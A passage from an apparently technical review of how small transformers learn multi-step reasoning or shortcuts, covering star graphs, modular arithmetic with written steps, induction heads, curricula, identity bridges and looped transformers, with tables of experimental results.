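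Answer-only feedback can even work at ten links if the task allows a shortcut. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), a model memorised one very large star graph by training on its individual links, rather than receiving a new graph with each question. It also learned the first node on the path to some targets, with no feedback on the rest of the path. It could then name the first node for targets on arms it had never traced, with up to 100% accuracy on some graphs.

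The model's internal vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm had become similar, so it could pick the neighbour of the start that most resembled the target. This takes one comparison however long the arm is. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors so that this similarity couldn't develop, learning failed. The model's success at ten links therefore depended on a shortcut and doesn't show that it learned to take ten steps.

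Xu and colleagues think their result is good for safety. If models can't discover deep plans internally, they have to write out their reasoning for complex tasks, where people can check it. Whether this applies to ordinary language models depends on how typical star graphs are. Xu and colleagues consider star graphs especially easy, because the same simple operation solves every depth, but Frydenlund thinks they are unusually hard to learn for their size, because they contain no smaller problems for a model to learn from. He expects the failure to matter much less in richer tasks. The results with mixed distances favour Frydenlund's view, since ordinary training data also contain problems of many depths.

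## When written steps are followed and later ignored

Models could solve much longer star graphs when they wrote out each node, because they could read back one result before computing the next. But a model that writes a step doesn't have to use it. In the arithmetic study by Wang, Alazali and Zhong, small transformers first based their answers on the one step they wrote, then later ignored it. This reverses the usual order, in which a shortcut comes before the full method.

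### Changing one number

The earlier training line was 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96, in arithmetic modulo 97. Suppose a researcher changes the 18 to 40 before the model answers. A stepwise model computes 40 − 19 and answers 21, while a model that gives skip-step answers still answers 96.

The main models had three layers, each with two attention heads. They trained for 62,500 steps on two million examples, with loss computed on the written step and the answer but not on the question.

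Wang and colleagues added errors to the training data. After generating a correct line, they sometimes replaced numbers in the question with random ones, and separately did the same to the written step, but they left the final answer unchanged. For example, a line might read 2 × 9 − 19, then 55 − 19, then 96, where the question gives the right answer but the step gives 36. By setting the two error rates, the researchers controlled whether the question or the written step was the better guide to the answer.

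Their main measure is the interventional non-flip rate,

$$\text{INR} = \frac{\text{number of lines where the answer survives a change to the step}}{\text{number of lines tested}}.$$

INR is close to 0 for a stepwise model and close to 1 for a model that gives skip-step answers. Because INR depends only on the model's most probable answer, a second measure compares the probabilities of all the answers before and after the change. A third measure requires no intervention. It is calculated from lines where the model itself wrote a wrong step, and is the share of those lines that still ended in the right answer.

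### From the step to the question

With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of written steps, training went through four phases.

1. **Format.** Within about 1,000 training steps, the model learned where to put the operators and arrows.
2. **Stepwise.** The answer followed the written step. Accuracy was about 90%, the share of lines with an intact step.
3. **Mixed.** When the question and the step agreed, the model gave their shared answer. When they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers.
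4. **Skip-step.** The answer followed the question, and accuracy rose to about 99%.

Accuracy didn't improve in the mixed phase, but the model's uncertainty rose. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one number and $\ln 97 \approx 4.57$ when it spreads the probability evenly over 97 numbers.

Accuracy plateaued at 90%, then rose to 99% when the model stopped relying on its written step. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve could easily think the model had begun with a partial shortcut and then learned the full method.

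Wang and colleagues think that the model learns to check its own work in the mixed phase. As evidence, they report that last-layer activations began to differ sharply between consistent and inconsistent lines in that phase, and that the difference faded in the skip-step phase. But the last layer determines the output, so its activations would have to differ if the model was confident on one kind of line and unsure on the other. A similar change in the attention scores is somewhat better evidence. Activation patching could test whether the model uses such a check to set its confidence.

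### Why the question wins

The error rates explain why a model would eventually abandon the step. Since the errors are independent, there are four kinds of line:

| Question | Written step | Share of lines | Which leads to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 | Both |
| Intact | Corrupted | 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 | Question |
| Corrupted | Intact | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | Step |
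| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | Neither |

This ignores the roughly one in 97 corrupted expressions that give the right result by chance. When the question and the step disagree, the question is right 0.099/0.009 = 11 times as often as the step.

We can also work out the lowest loss on the final answer that each method allows. A stepwise model does best by giving 90% of its probability to the answer the step implies and dividing the rest among the other 96 numbers. Its average loss is then

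$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{96} \approx 0.78.$$

The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 90% | 0.78 |
| Mixed, with an even spread when the two disagree | 89% | 0.50 |
| Skip-step | 99% | 0.10 |
| Best possible use of both | 99% | 0.04 |

Moving from stepwise to mixed reduces the model's loss by about a third but does not improve its accuracy. This fits the training curves, in which the loss kept falling and most of its sharp drops came at phase changes.

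The last row shows that the step still affects even the ideal model's predictions. The model gives almost all its probability to one answer when the question and the step agree, but when they disagree, it gives about 91% to the question's answer and 8% to the step's. According to the study's appendix, the trained model's predictions came very close to this ideal. The step probably no longer changed the trained model's top answer but still affected its confidence, an effect INR can't detect.

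### Models that stop at an earlier phase

Other error rates kept the model from reaching the skip-step phase:

| Errors in question | Errors in step | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise |

In the last case the step is the better guide, so the model has little reason to leave it.

The study gives two explanations for the middle case. According to the main text, combining the question and the step gives the lowest loss. According to the appendix, the model had not reached the best possible predictions by the end of training and may have been stuck near a local minimum or a saddle point.

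The appendix's account fits the numbers better. If the error rates are equal, one of the two answers is right in about 95% of disagreements. An ideal model would therefore give each answer about 47% of its probability in these cases, and its average loss would be 0.21. A model that instead spread its probability evenly over all 97 numbers would have an average loss of 0.87, which is worse than the 0.78 a stepwise model could achieve. The trained model's predictions were therefore probably less even than the description of the mixed phase suggests.

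Wang and colleagues looked for the point where the strategy changes by holding the error rate in the question fixed and varying the error rate in the written step from 0.1% to 90%. INR stayed near zero up to a threshold and then rose steeply. When errors were rare, the threshold was higher than the error rate in the question. As Zhong (2026) notes in *emergent reasoning*, a blog post about the study, models kept following a step that was slightly less reliable than the question. With 1% of questions corrupted, the switch must come at a step error rate between 1% and 10%.

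With no errors, INR was zero. Answers that skipped the step would also have brought the loss to zero, so the data can't explain why the model used the step.

These thresholds apply to models after 62,500 training steps. More training generally pushed models towards skip-step answers, so a model just below the threshold might still switch later. The random seed used to generate the training data also affected when the phases changed and, for some models, which phase they ended in.

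Larger models can switch quickly. A five-layer model went through the stepwise phase and returned to an INR of 1 between about 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, without a visible rise in uncertainty. The mixed phase reappeared when the researchers raised the modulus to 113. Testing only the finished five-layer model would not reveal that it had ever followed its written step.

### The simpler computation still comes first

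The order of learning is unusual, but it fits the idea that networks learn simpler rules first. A model that reads 18 − 19 needs only one subtraction, with 97² = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. Answering from the question requires combining a multiplication and a subtraction, with 97³ = 912,673 possible inputs. In the star graph, guessing an arm saves the model the work of tracing it, but here a model that ignores the written intermediate result has to compute it again internally.

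If models ignore the written step because the question is simple, they should follow it for longer on a harder question. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions of the form (a + b) × c − d. The written step covered the addition and the multiplication, which again left a single subtraction. It took more errors in the step than before to make models stop following it. The harder task also used a modulus of 29 instead of 97, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the change.

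A model might also use the written step simply because it comes right before the answer. To check this, the researchers reversed the order, so that a line read 18 − 19, then 2 × 9 − 19, then 96. When the data had no errors, the model still based its answer on 18 − 19, evidently because that expression was easier, regardless of its position.

The reversed lines also expose a weakness in the measure that involves no intervention. In the study's table, the share of wrong written steps followed by a right answer went from 0 to 1 (the accompanying text gives the opposite direction). Many products equal 18 modulo 97, so the model could seldom reproduce the original 2 × 9, but it could still answer from the expression it had been given. A wrong step followed by a right answer can therefore show that the model ignored what it wrote, but not which expression is simpler.

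Models can also ignore their written steps at first and follow them later, which is the more familiar order. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) taught 12-layer transformers invented facts, similar to people's heights, about 1,000 entities. The models then had to write down the relevant values before naming, say, the tallest of three people. Partway through training, they often gave the right answer after a wrong written step, and only later did the steps and answers match.

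Simplicity could also explain this. Models trained to name the tallest person directly got 91% of new cases right, compared with 96% for models that wrote the values out, so the direct answer can't have been much harder to learn. But Pengmei and colleagues inferred the early phase from how often steps and answers were correct, which is weaker evidence than altering a step would give. A model can get one height slightly wrong and still pick the tallest person from its own figures, and a random guess among three people is right a third of the time.

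### Questions that give the answer away

Wang and colleagues also tested whether easy cues in a question make a model more likely to ignore the written step. These lines had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, then d × c, then the answer, with arithmetic modulo 38. The researchers treated a value of 0, 2 or 19 for c as a cue that the answer was probably 0.

The three cues differ greatly in strength. If $c$ is 0, the answer is always 0. If $c$ is 19, the answer is 0 whenever $d$ is even, which is half the time. If $c$ is 2, the answer is 0 only when $d$ is 0 or 19, which is about 5% of the time.

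The study reports that INR was lower on lines with a cue than on the full test set, and takes this as a sign of more skip-step answers. This seems contradictory, because a lower INR would mean that the answer changed more often when the step did. "Lower" is probably a slip for "higher", since the figure caption says that INR became large early in training, and the appendix reports that the other two measures also pointed to less use of the step on lines with a cue.

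Even a higher INR would be hard to interpret. When $c$ is 0, changing $d$ doesn't change $d \times 0$, so a perfectly stepwise model would keep its answer. When $c$ is 19, about half of changes to $d$ leave the product the same. A stepwise model would have an INR of about 50% on these lines, instead of the usual 0, if the researchers altered only $d$. INR would have to exceed that baseline to show that cues encourage skip-step answers.

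### Longer reasoning, larger models and reinforcement learning

The arithmetic study covers only tiny models, one written step and ordinary next-token training, so errors may affect longer reasoning differently. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers to write out a long search before solving a maze. Models trained on searches taken from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct searches, though swapping only some of the searches reduced accuracy.

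Some evidence from larger models suggests that accuracy can rise while reliance on intermediate steps falls. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to answer questions about which of two things a chain of facts leads to. During training, they gradually replaced the written steps with internal vectors that the model fed back to itself. They then edited one fact so that the other answer became correct. Over ten epochs in the middle of training, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, the share where it switched to the new answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

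This test changes the question, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the step. A model that computed the skip-step answer correctly would adjust its answer to the edited question, so GPT-2 must have been using some partial shortcut. Late in training, it answered 97% of questions correctly after edits that left the answer the same but only 21% after edits that changed it, so editing alone did not cause the errors. Replacing the internal vectors with random noise also had less and less effect on its answers.

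The decline depends on the training method and the task. Models trained with a different method for replacing written steps hardly responded to the edits at any point. When Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 on school maths problems, the internal vectors lost influence if the model chose between two answers but gained influence if it had to produce the number.

The effect of altering a written step is also harder to interpret in language models, because the text often states the final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school maths problems and gave them to Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the line stating the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which shows that the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

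In another test, Garcia put a wrong final answer after correct working. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always got the question wrong, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends checking how well a model does with the question alone, then noting where the text states the answer, then corrupting each part of the reasoning in turn. Wang and colleagues' step, 18 − 19, avoids the copying problem because it doesn't contain 96.

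Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its final answers doesn't reliably make the model use its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B this way on 40 tasks. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. The reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the tasks. Models trained to answer directly did about as well on tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow.

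## Training choices that change the strategy

Wang, Alazali and Zhong could make the same network follow its written step or ignore it by changing how often the training data contained errors. Other researchers changed a model's method by giving one early prediction 40 times its usual weight in the loss, or by training the model to predict parity first. A trainer can also vary the data, add easier instances, give feedback on intermediate results or reuse the same layers. Each of these choices helps with a particular failure, and some worsen performance on other tasks.

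### Varying the distances

Suppose a marker appears twice in a sequence, and after the second marker the model has to repeat whatever followed the first. With dots for filler, a sequence might read

· · · ★ R · · · ★

and the answer is R. An induction head solves this by finding the earlier marker and copying the next token. But if the two stretches of filler always have the same length, R is always at the halfway point. Here the second marker is at position 9 and R is at position 5. Copying the halfway token is a shortcut that gives 100% accuracy on such data and fails when the stretches differ in length.

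Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out which of the two a one-layer transformer learns. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences whose stretches of filler have length $\ell$. The outcome depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The model learns the induction head and handles unequal stretches when $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of different markers. Above that threshold, the shortcut dominates.

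The ratio compares two signals at the start of training. One is a set of positional links, such as "from position 9, look at position 5", each strengthened only by sequences with one particular filler length. The other is the rule "look at what followed this marker", which is strengthened by sequences of every length. Training on more filler lengths therefore weakens each positional link but not the rule. The rule becomes weaker when there are more markers, because the model has to learn it separately for each one.

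The division by $\ell$ reflects that longer sequences give weaker signals, since the untrained model spreads its attention over more tokens. A range of long fillers therefore works better than an equally wide range of short ones:

| Filler lengths, all equally common | $R$ |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.41 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

Longer sequences also take more compute to process. Kawata and colleagues calculate that the suitable mix that needs the least compute uses lengths from 1 to $N$, with each length's share proportional to the length. With four markers, that means lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 in shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This calculation sets the dividing line at exactly $1/N$, whereas the theorem fixes it only up to a constant factor.

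In the experiments, accuracy on unequal stretches tended to rise as the range of training lengths widened, and models needed a wider range when there were more markers. With narrow ranges, many wrong answers were the halfway token. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but with a less sharp transition. The theorem covers a more artificial case, in which two weight matrices each get one large update. Its model also receives the previous token at every position, so it doesn't have to learn that half of the induction head.

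With enough variety in the training sequences, the model learned the general rule even though the halfway rule still worked on every one of them. This result is more useful for shortcuts that nobody has noticed, since a trainer who knew about this one could include unequal stretches to rule it out.

### Too few rules, or not quite enough

A model trained on moderately varied data can learn a general method and later lose it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before, much like the task of Edelman and colleagues. All the training sequences came from a fixed set of $K$ rules. A two-layer transformer could count pairs of symbols as it read, which works for any rule, or it could recognise which of the $K$ rules was in use and recall its probabilities.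 Recognition needs fewer symbols, so it predicts the training sequences better, but it doesn't work for a new rule.

All the models began by counting single symbols. What came next depended on $K$:

| Number of rules | Later stages of training |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold | The model memorises the rules |
| Between the thresholds | It learns to count pairs, then memorises the rules |
| Above an upper threshold | It learns to count pairs and keeps doing so |

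Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits for memorisation and pair counting. Above that threshold, pair counting, the general method, appears after the same amount of training regardless of the number of rules, so extra rules seem to slow memorisation rather than speed up pair counting.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many rules the network can store. Between the thresholds, the general method lasts for a time roughly proportional to

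$$\frac{1}{(K_2 - K)^2},$$

where $K_2$ is the upper threshold. Halving the distance to $K_2$ makes the general phase last about four times as long. The claim that it lasts forever above $K_2$ is a hypothesis based partly on this trend. Below $K_2$, a trainer who tests only new sequences from the old rules would see the loss improve while the model lost its ability to handle new ones.

### Keeping the premises in order

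Variety can also make the stepwise strategy harder to learn. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

m = 16 − 5; z = 11 − m; b = z + 22

with arithmetic modulo 23. The model had to give b without writing out m or z. Training problems had one to five steps.

When the equations were always in the order of calculation, the model scored 100% on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Activation patching showed that the first number's influence passed from the end of one equation to the end of the next in successively higher layers. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second result the same, the effect of the change faded from the third equation on.

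Another test limited how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when a token could see only its own equation, but recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation. Pairing would have needed information from further back. Together these tests are good evidence for a stepwise strategy, and 12 layers are more than enough for seven steps.

A model trained on equations in varying order did much worse, even when the test equations were in order. Its accuracy fell from 100% on two steps to 43% on five. The errors depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as z = 11 − m does:

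| Equations that subtract a variable | Accuracy on five-step problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

A blind guess is right about 4% of the time. The pattern suggests a partial shortcut in which the model adds all the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. This works if no equation subtracts a variable. In the example above, the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23, but the right answer is 22. The stepwise model's accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables.

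Variety helped with the markers because varying the distances weakened the shortcut and left the induction head as easy to learn as before. It hurt here because shuffling the equations makes the stepwise strategy harder, as the model must first find the equation that comes next. Shuffling also leaves this shortcut intact, since a sum doesn't depend on order.

Lin and colleagues point out that with the fixed order, the model never has to track variables, because the one it needs always comes from the previous equation. A model that relies on this would presumably fail on shuffled equations.

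Language models from 2024 had a similar weakness when they answered directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable, which was worse than its accuracy on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. This is consistent with the models using the shortcut, but such subtractions may also be harder for them for other reasons.

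### Adding one hop at a time

Models often fail at long chains because they never learn how to take the first few steps. Kohli and colleagues trained a model on their network of invented facts using a strict curriculum. They started with single facts and two-hop questions, and added three-hop questions only after the model scored above 95% on new two-hop questions. They added longer questions by the same rule, and kept the earlier ones in training so that the model would not forget them.

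A looped model trained with a varying number of passes needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn four-hop questions, but relatively few more to reach 19 hops. Once it had reached 20, as few as 50 more steps on only 21-hop questions raised its accuracy on them above 90%. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that discovering a strategy is the main obstacle, at least when the network can reuse it for longer chains.

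Depth still limits how many hops a model can handle when it is trained with the curriculum. A plain four-layer model got no further than two or three hops, and models with more layers or more passes through the same layers generally got further. Kohli and colleagues assumed from earlier work that a curriculum was needed and did not compare it with training on all lengths at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

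Short examples also help less if the model learns a different method for each length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* found that transformers do this when composing permutations, so each additional length needs much of its own training data. A curriculum may also not determine which method the model learns, as when Li and colleagues lengthened their permutation sequences in stages. In path-finding, by contrast, training on a mix of short and long distances led the model to search rather than guess.

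### Short examples when only the answer earns a reward

Reinforcement learning on final answers makes easy instances even more important. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with two separate chains of $n$ nodes each. The model receives a starting node and all the links in arbitrary order, and may write any number of nodes. The attempt ends when the model writes the last node of either chain, and the model earns a reward if that chain is the right one.

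At first, the model moves forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps to a distant node. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward doesn't depend on its earlier steps. If 10% of steps are jumps and the rest go forward, the model reaches the end without a jump 73% of the time from three steps away, but only 0.5% of the time from 50 steps away. At that distance, nearly every reward is random.

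The theorems make this precise. If a share $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the time needed for each written step to go forward with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ grows no faster than

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The resulting model also works on longer chains than it trained on. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of $n$ from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

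These results apply to a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. The positive theorem also excludes examples of medium difficulty, though the researchers think only their proof needs this condition. Experiments without most of the assumptions gave similar results.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 3B on systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, a measure of how much reasoning a problem requires:

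| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better after training on problems of complexity 10 or lower than after training only on the kind of problem used in the test. Simple examples still helped when the researchers kept the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest problems constant, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. In a version with a single chain of equations, the model traced the chain backwards and then calculated forwards in 98 of 100 correct solutions.

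Training on the hardest problems did not fail as completely as the theorem would suggest, perhaps because a pretrained model wanders less. A model trained only on very simple problems also failed at complexity 15. The researchers don't know the smallest mix that works.

### Giving feedback on intermediate results

A trainer can give a model feedback on intermediate results instead of waiting for the model to discover them. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) varied how often this feedback came. They turned the cups puzzle into a Python session in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements show some of the values. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, on sessions of 64 commands.

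The model rapidly lost the ability to track swaps as the spacing between print statements grew from one command to four. It did not learn the task when each command could rearrange all five variables at once. A transformer with 280 million parameters, trained from scratch on such sessions, also failed to learn it. A recurrent network of the same size learned from the same data and remained accurate on longer sessions with less frequent prints, so the data contained enough information to learn the task.

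The model is trained to predict each printed value and can also read it back later. Frequent prints therefore shorten the stretch that the model has to track by itself, which may make the task easier without teaching the model to track for longer. For this reason, the researchers printed only part of the state. A full printout would let the model ignore every earlier command. Real programs are also harder to track because a swap may depend on a random number or some other value that the session never shows.

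Feedback on intermediate results also doesn't determine how a model computes them. Li and colleagues' models received feedback on every running product and still learned forms of pairing. The triangle models became stepwise only if training began without such feedback.

### Adding examples with no hops

Sometimes a model knows every fact it needs but can't combine them. It may have learned that Ann's employer is Acme and that Acme's city is Leeds, yet fail when asked for the city of Ann's employer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) proposes adding training examples such as "Acme → Acme", which require no hops and are called an identity bridge.

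They argue that ordinary training never links Acme as an answer to Acme as part of a question. They tested this with activation patching, replacing the internal state for "Acme" in "Acme, city" with the state the model had formed after "Ann, employer". A model trained without the bridge could not then find the city.

With the bridge, models trained only on single facts and zero-hop examples could answer two-hop questions. When each person had only one relation to a company, LLaMA-style, Qwen3-style and Gemma-style models reached nearly 100% accuracy. Removing or corrupting some of the zero-hop examples brought accuracy down to close to the share left intact.

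The mechanism is not what the name suggests. The researchers analysed a simplified model in which every input token has a row of scores for all possible answers, and the model adds up the rows:

1. The fact about Acme's city and the zero-hop example together give Acme's row high scores for both Leeds and Acme.
2. The fact about Ann's employer gives Ann's row a high score for Acme.
3. Gradient descent favours score tables whose rows share a common structure, as measured by a quantity called the nuclear norm. The simplest such table makes Ann's row resemble Acme's, so it also gives Leeds a high score.
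4. When the question asks for a city, the "city" row raises the scores of all cities, and Ann's row favours Leeds among them.

The model has linked Ann directly to Leeds and never computes Acme. Without the zero-hop examples, Acme's row has a high score only for Leeds and Ann's row has one only for Acme, so the two rows share no high-scoring answer. The researchers proved that when each person has one relation, the simplified model succeeds with the bridge and fails without it.

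They describe this solution as "clearly a form of shortcut pattern". It works less well when a person has several relations to companies, such as employer, bank and landlord. Ann is then linked to several cities, and the links alone don't indicate which one the question is about. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose from one to nine in GPT-2, the newer designs and the simplified model.

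Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, recovered much of the lost accuracy. These changes also brought the internal state after "Ann, employer" closer to the one for "Acme", as a stepwise strategy would require. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the model uses the state as an intermediate result.

The researchers looked for the same shortcut in pretrained language models. After training on single facts, the models gave a higher probability to the two-hop answer even when the prompt left out the first relation, for example by asking for the city where "the novel" was born instead of the novel's author. The models may have learned a direct link from the novel to the city, or they may have treated the question as being about the author and then taken two steps.

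### Repeating the same layers

Kohli and colleagues approached the same problem by changing the network. An ordinary transformer does the first lookup in its early layers and the second in later ones, so it cannot use a fact stored only in the early layers for the second lookup. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so every stored fact is available on every pass.

To test this, Kohli and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions, then asked two-hop questions built only from those facts. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed completely. A model that ran the same four layers twice learned to answer some of these questions, and running the layers four times cut the training needed from about 7,000 epochs to 2,000. Unlike the models with the identity bridge, the models in this experiment were trained on many other two-hop questions.

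Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared looped and ordinary models with the same total depth. Each input lists the links of a cycle of 16 nodes in random order, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from the start. The table shows how many of five runs mastered all distances from 1 to 15:

| Learning rate | 4 layers run 8 times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
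| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The looped model's main advantage is therefore that it trains successfully at a wider range of learning rates. Adding a loss on the outputs of layers 8, 16 and 24, with the same targets as the final layer, also helped the ordinary model, which then succeeded in two of five runs at the highest learning rate. On cycles of 32 nodes, the ordinary model never got past one hop, and the looped model reached six hops in one of three runs.

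Only the looped models began with certain output weights at zero, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Kohli and colleagues found that looped models trained erratically without this initialization. But it can't explain the whole difference, because a block of 16 layers run twice started the same way and never solved the task.

### Does each loop take one hop?

It can, but the number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the model has. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to find when each node on an eight-hop walk became readable:

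| Model | Loops | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs |
| 4 layers | 8 | Roughly one hop per loop, with a slow start and some double hops |
| 8 layers | 4 | Several hops per loop |

The third run of the two-layer model may have used a shortcut, because the answer became readable but hops 2 to 7 never did. In the 32-layer model that succeeded at the lower learning rate, no hops were readable in the first 25 layers on four-hop walks, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. This model may also have gone step by step, but only in those late layers.

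Activation patching gave mixed support for the idea that the four-layer model's state holds only the current node. When the researchers copied in the state from a walk on the same cycle with a different start, the model finished that other walk. If the state held only the current node, copying it into a walk on a different cycle should make the model continue from that node along the new cycle's links. This happened in only one of five runs.

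Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found a simple rule for the speed. Their models had to give every running product of a sequence of permutations, as Li and colleagues' models did. But instead of pairing, the looped models extended the solved part of the sequence by a constant number of positions per loop. That number was close to

$$v \approx \frac{\text{sequence length in training}}{\text{number of loops in training}}.$$

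For permutations of four objects, the measured speeds were:

| Loops for a sequence of length $n$ | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4.00 |

The models learned to solve only as many positions per loop as they needed to finish the sequence. So in this task, sharing weights between loops changed the method from pairing to working through the sequence in order. Some of the work must still happen in parallel within each loop, because a two-layer block that solves four positions per loop can't be composing one permutation per layer.

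Extra loops at test time improve accuracy up to a point. On sequences of 32 permutations, one group of models averaged 69% accuracy with the eight loops used in training and 97% with 16, but 78% with 48. Kohli and colleagues saw a similar decline, which was slower when the number of loops had varied during training.

Many runs also failed to learn some tasks from scratch. Permutations of five objects were especially hard, apparently because a model has to learn a 120 × 120 table of products while also learning to apply it in sequence. Teaching the products first solved this. Zhang and colleagues also transferred a working method by starting a new model from a trained one and changing the number of loops, and the new model then adjusted its speed. Forcing the order by revealing one permutation per loop was less reliable, and failed in cases where training without this constraint succeeded.

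### Matching the choice to the failure

The table includes three remedies from earlier experiments: reweighting the loss, replacing operations that merge states, and mixing distances in graphs.

| Training choice | Failure it addresses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary distances within the input | Copying from a fixed position | More markers require more variety |
| Train on more rules | Memorising the training rules | With too few, the general method disappears again |
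| Keep premises in a fixed order | Adding up numbers without following the variables | The method may depend on that order |
| Add one hop at a time | Never discovering the first few steps | Depth still limits the number of hops |
| Include short examples in reinforcement learning | Rewards that carry almost no information | Very short examples alone are not enough |
| Reveal intermediate results often | Losing track of the state | May shorten the task instead of teaching it |
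| Add zero-hop examples | Knowing two facts but failing to combine them | Produces a shortcut that weakens with more relations |
| Run the same layers repeatedly | Facts that later layers can't use, or pairing where the trainer wants steps in order | Too many loops reduce accuracy |
| Give more weight to predictions the shortcut can't make | A shortcut that works almost from the start | The trainer must know which predictions those are |
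| Replace operations that merge states | Answering from the last few symbols | Pairing remains possible |
| Mix short and long distances in graphs | Guessing among the branches | Success becomes rarer as graphs grow |
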